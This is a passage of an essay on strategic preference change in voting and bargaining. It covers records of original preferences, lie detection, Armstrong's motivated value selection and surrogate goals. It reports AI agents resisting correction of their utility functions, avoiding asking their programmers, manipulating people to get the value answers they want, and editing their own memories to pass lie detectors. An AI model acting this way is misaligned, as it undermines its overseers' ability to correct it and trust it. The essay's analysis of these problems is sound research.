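$$\tilde u_i(x') - t' - \max\{0, \max_a [\tilde u_i(a) - u_i(a)]\} \le u_i(x) - t$$

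for every person, every change and all values the others may have. The person enjoys $x'$ by the changed values but pays as much for the change as the largest increase in the value of any option. The value of $x'$ can't have risen by more than that, so the left side is never larger than $u_i(x') - t'$, the result by the original values. Every strategyproof mechanism is therefore commitment-proof. Some mechanisms that are only commitment-proof choose efficiently and also have payments that add up to zero. The weaker condition depends on the chance to invest later, though. Without it, Tomoeda shows, no mechanism can guarantee efficient investment in every equilibrium.

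Strategyproofness alone doesn't guarantee sensible investment either. Akbarpour and colleagues describe an algorithm that fills a limited space with bidders' items. If one item accounts for at least 99 percent of the total value, the algorithm packs only that item. Otherwise it finds the best combination. This never loses more than 1 percent of the possible value, and suitable prices make it strategyproof. Suppose one bidder's item is worth 0.1 and gets in for free alongside another worth 1. If that bidder spends 200 to raise the item's value to 200.2, the bidder gains 0.1, but the algorithm drops the other item. The total benefit after subtracting the 200 is 0.2, whereas packing both items would have given 1.2.

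These results offer little help with ordinary voting, which has no payments. But they show that the link between lying about preferences and changing them does not come only from judging by the original preferences. The link also appears for people who are happy with their new preferences, as long as they have to pay for them.

### The case for counting what an agent used to want

If the rule counts the original rankings, voters 1 and 2 keep b, the winner they would have had if voter 3 had not changed its preferences. They did nothing to deserve a worse result. Voter 3 also has no reason to make a change that it might regret by its original values. When Ann and Bo could each come to insist on $80 out of $100, each could expect only $32. If each bargained on the basis of the other's original preferences, each would get $50.

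Tom Shlomi and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this idea in 2022, in the comments on David Udell's post about bargaining, *Abadarian Trades* (2022). The post recommends always accepting a split that you consider fair, and accepting an unfair one only with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing by offering it. In Shlomi's example, a fair deal is worth $10 to each side, and the other trader offers one that gives them $15 and you $4. You should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time, so that the other trader expects slightly less than $10.

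Kokotajlo asked whether the other side could exploit this method by choosing a utility function that made an unfair deal look fair. Shlomi agreed that honesty was a problem for every method that leaves no possible improvement unused. He thought successors and modified agents raise a similar problem, and that you need to bargain with a successor as if it had its creator's utility function, and with a modified agent as if it had its original one.

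Kokotajlo was less worried because he had in mind AI systems that can read one another's minds. Shlomi answered that mind reading doesn't solve the problem of agents that have strategically changed themselves, but that existing bargaining theory should work if agents can also see each other's *histories* and try to bargain well. Kokotajlo had meant that situation, and imagined a French and a Russian AI that could each see logs of everything the other had thought, through every modification and back to its predecessors.

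In the $100 example, suppose Ann now insists on $80 and Bo can see that she used to care only about money. He treats $50 each as fair and accepts her demand with a probability just below 5/8. Ann then expects slightly less than $50, so the change wasn't worth making by her original preferences. But if she makes it anyway, Bo expects only about $12.50, when he could have had $20 by accepting for certain. The method deters Ann only if she believes that Bo will stick to it.

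### What a complete record achieves

Suppose the official has a complete record $r$ of the rankings that all voters held on some starting date, and the rule $f$ picks the winner from this record. Voter $i$ may later adopt any ranking it likes, but that doesn't change $r$. With or without the change, the winner is $f(r)$, and the voter's gain by its original utilities is

$$u_i(f(r)) - u_i(f(r)) = 0.$$

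This holds for every rule $f$, for every voter and even for groups of voters who change together. So with a complete record, every rule is modification-proof, including the Borda count. Voter 3 can adopt the ranking a, c, d, b, but b still wins by 8 points to 7.

The proof is short because it assumes an accurate record that covers every voter and that voters can't alter. The official can't compile this record just by asking. If voter 3 knows that its answer at registration will count at the election, it will report a, c, d, b, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the registration instead of the vote.

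For a software voter, the official could store a copy of its goals, or just a digital fingerprint of them taken on the starting date. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the goals, but if the voter later hands over its own copy of them, the official can check whether that copy matches the fingerprint.

### Asking a changed voter about its past

Without a record, the official might ask voters what they used to want. But this gives voter 3 a reason to lie, because it ranks b last after its change. If it truthfully says that it used to rank the options a, b, c, d, then b wins. If it claims that it always ranked them a, c, d, b, then the winner is a, its first choice both before and after the change.

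Any rule meant to use original rankings has this problem, not just the Borda count. With the other voters' answers fixed, let $F(P)$ be the winner when a voter claims to have started with the ranking $P$. For the truth always to be the voter's best answer, a voter who started with $P$ must never prefer $F(R)$ to $F(P)$, for any other ranking $R$. But the voter now acts on their changed ranking, which could be anything. If $F(P)$ and $F(R)$ are different options, some changed rankings put $F(R)$ higher, and a voter with one of those will lie. So $F(P)$ and $F(R)$ must be the same for all $P$ and $R$, which means the rule can get truthful answers about original rankings only if those answers don't affect the winner.

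This result is more restrictive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it applies even to dictatorships. A dictator who used to want *a* and now wants *b* will say they always wanted *b*.

Asking voters about their past preferences can also create a problem where none existed. If a lie detector can read only a voter's present goals, a voter 3 whose preferences haven't changed can't lie about those goals, but it can lie about its past. It could claim that it used to rank the options a, c, d, b and has since changed its mind, and the official would count the invented ranking.

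A lie detector that also covered memories would catch this only if the voter still remembered its earlier preferences. An agent that can edit its goals may be able to edit its memories too. Voter 3 could make itself believe that it had always ranked b last, and so pass the test.

Other people's memories are harder to edit, but those people may have their own interests in the election. In the plurality vote, Ben's favourite was b, and b won once Cleo ranked it first. If an official asked Ben whether Cleo had always ranked b first, he would get his favourite by saying yes.

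### The claims of the present voter

Suppose the official has a perfect record of the voters' earlier preferences, and all three voters in the Borda election then learn that a and b have taken bribes. Each now ranks c first, but the official consults the record and declares b the winner.

This result shows that the record avoids the impossibility by making the outcome independent of what the voters want now. A rule that elects the same option whatever the present preferences is trivially strategyproof, and no present voter is a dictator because none has any influence.

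Voters also have to live with the result under their present preferences. A bus stop placed to suit residents' former tastes may please none of them today. A defender of original preferences can reply that voters who changed their preferences strategically brought this on themselves, but that doesn't apply to people who changed for other reasons.

AI designers have another reason not to treat a system's original goals as authoritative. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the system's first utility function contains a mistake, the designers may want to correct the function, and a realistic agent will resist. A rule that counted original goals would keep giving weight to the mistake after the designers had fixed it.

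*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of an agent whose current values keep it from learning which values are right. The agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Judged by its current values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. If it judged each outcome by the values it would have by then, asking would be worth the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, so it would ask.

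The official can allow for learning by separating voters' goals from their beliefs. If voter 3 is on record as wanting an honest candidate, the official can apply that old goal to the new evidence about bribes. The official should use the public evidence and not the voter's own beliefs, because otherwise a strategic voter could gain by coming to believe that b is corrupt. This might work for software that stores its goals separately, but few people could say which of their political opinions are goals and which are beliefs.

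Another way is to give some weight to both sets of preferences. Under the Borda count, suppose voter 3's changed ranking has weight $w$ and the original ranking has weight $1-w$. Option a gets 7 points for any $w$, and b gets $6 + 2(1-w)$. So b wins if the original ranking has more weight, a wins if the changed ranking has more, and they tie if the weights are equal. This compromise makes strategic changes less effective and still lets changes of mind count to some extent, but it needs the same record as counting only the original preferences.

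### Expensive tastes

Political philosophers have a similar argument about how to treat people who acquire expensive tastes. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, distinguishes *equality of welfare*, under which everybody should end up equally well off, from *equality of resources*, under which everybody should have an equal share of resources. The two principles imply different ways for a wealthy man to divide his money among several children, one of them blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes.

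Dworkin objects to equality of welfare because it would compensate people for expensive tastes they cultivated on purpose. Suppose Ann and Bo share $120 and get one unit of welfare from each dollar, so each receives $60. Ann then develops a taste for rare wines, and a unit of welfare now costs her $2. To make their welfare equal again, Ann has to receive $80 and Bo $40, which gives each of them 40 units. Equality of resources would leave them with $60 each.

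Whether Ann has gained depends on which preferences we judge by. She has 40 units of welfare instead of 60 by her new tastes, so she would have done better not to change. But her $80 is worth 80 units by her old tastes. Equality of welfare therefore gives her a strategic reason to cultivate the taste only if she judges the result by her original preferences. Bo loses $20 in either case.

Some egalitarians reply that a just society should compensate people only for bad luck. Someone who chose to develop an expensive taste was not unlucky, so Bo owes Ann nothing, though he might owe something to someone who couldn't help having one. Dworkin later answered that this position either amounts to ordinary equality of welfare or relies on a dubious account of luck.

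If the reply works, a voting rule could count a person's changed preferences unless that person chose the change, instead of counting everyone's original preferences or everyone's changed ones. Applying this would require knowing how each preference came about, which a list of old rankings doesn't show.

### Early changes and new agents

A record protects a rule only against changes after the starting date. If the official records rankings on 1 January, voter 3 can change on 31 December. The record will then contain the new ranking (a, c, d, b), and a will win.

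An earlier date makes strategic changes harder but not impossible, because voters know less about the options and about each other. A voter might still come to detest whichever option turns out to be their favourite's main rival, which can benefit the voter whatever the options are. The official can prevent strategic changes completely by recording the rankings before anyone expects the rule to use them. A new institution can do this for its first voters, but not for those who join later.

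Newly created agents have no earlier preferences to record. Shlomi suggested treating a successor as though it had its creator's utility function. This removes the incentive to create voters with strategically chosen goals, but agents still have an incentive to create more voters. In the Borda election, two extra copies of voter 3's honest ballot were enough for candidate a to win. Voter 3 could therefore get that result without changing any preferences if it could make two copies of itself and each had a vote.

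The official could make all the copies share their creator's one vote. This works for copies that exist only to serve voter 3, but it would also deny every other created agent a vote of its own. Human children get their own votes when they grow up, even though their parents have a lot of influence over what they will want.

### Telling strategic changes from sincere ones

An official with a record of the original rankings could try to count sincere changes and disregard strategic ones. A simple test is whether the change improves the result by the voter's original ranking. If it does, the official counts the original ranking, and otherwise the changed one. When only one voter changes, this test makes any rule modification-proof, because the official disregards exactly the changes that the voter would originally have wanted to make.

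Suppose the voters learn that b has taken bribes. If only voter 1 reacts, and now ranks the options a, b, c, d, then a wins by 8 points to 7. Voter 1 originally liked b best, so a's win is not a gain by its old ranking, and the official counts the change. If instead only voter 3 reacts and moves b to the bottom, a also wins, but voter 3 already wanted that. The official therefore ignores the change, even though voter 3 learned the same thing as voter 1 and was just as sincere.

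When several voters change their preferences, the order in which the official checks them can matter. After the official accepts voter 1's change, a is already winning, so voter 3's change no longer improves anything and passes the test. If the official checks voter 3 first, voter 3's change fails.

The reasons behind a change would be better evidence than its effects, and the logs that Kokotajlo imagined might contain them. But agents can steer their own learning. Armstrong points out that an agent that learns its values by asking people might get the answers it wants by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or asking leading questions. Similarly, voter 3 could read only what critics of b have written, and every step of its change of mind would look like honest learning.

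Armstrong's proposed safeguard borrows from the theory of evidence. Before you look at a piece of evidence, you can't expect it to make you more confident on average, because if you could, you should already be more confident. Likewise, an agent shouldn't be able to do anything that would shift, on average, how likely it thinks it is that some value is the correct one. In symbols, if $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then

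$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid a)\big) = P(C(u))$$

for every action $a$ and every $u$. Voter 3 fails this test if it can predict that its reading will turn it against b.

Even this isn't quite enough. Suppose Armstrong's agent can produce three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier, cakes or deaths. It plans to produce three of whichever is easier, which is worth 1.5 by its half-and-half values. If it learned that the right option is the harder one, it would produce only one, worth 1. So it avoids learning this, even though it would remain just as uncertain whether cakes or deaths are right. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

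Designers might instead remove a voter's motive for changing its preferences. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that fully pursues one utility function before an authorised change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. A voter indifferent to all changes in its preferences would have no reason to change them to influence an election.

### Changes that leave everyone better off

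Some strategic changes of preference are worth keeping. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes in how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The group includes changes of preference among the commitments that can produce these improvements.

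One example is a *surrogate goal*, which an agent adopts so that others will aim their threats at something harmless. Suppose Bo demands $40 from Ann and threatens to burn down her warehouse, which would cost her $100 and him $5. Ann gives in 70 percent of the time, and otherwise Bo carries out the threat. Now suppose Ann visibly comes to care as much about a worthless painting as about the warehouse, and Bo could burn the painting at a cost of only $1. If she is as likely to give in as before, their expected results in money are:

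| Bo threatens | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | −$58 | $26.50 |
| The painting | −$28 | $27.70 |

Bo prefers to threaten the painting, and Ann is $30 better off by her original preferences. She is no better off by her changed preferences, because she now minds losing the painting as much as she would have minded losing the warehouse.

If Bo bargained with Ann as though she had only her original goals, the improvement would disappear, because he would see that she used to care nothing for the painting and would threaten the warehouse instead. Counting original preferences can also prevent voters from gaining. Under random dictatorship, two voters with different favourites could each get 0.8 instead of 0.5 if both came to rank a compromise first. A rule that used their original rankings would keep them at 0.5.

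An official could disregard a change only if it benefits the voter's original self at somebody else's expense. The rule would then no longer be strictly modification-proof, but any remaining incentives to change would be harmless. To apply this test, the official would need a record of everybody's original preferences, not just those of the voter who changed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a blanket ban on changing goals could also block these improvements. For example, if developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war that left no humans to ask. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted.

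Surrogate goals can also tempt agents to bargain harder. If Ann decides how often to give in while she still doesn't care about the painting, she has no reason to pay Bo anything, because she would lose nothing she values by refusing. Bo can foresee this and will go back to threatening the warehouse. The group argues that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever decides how to respond to the threats really minds if they are carried out.
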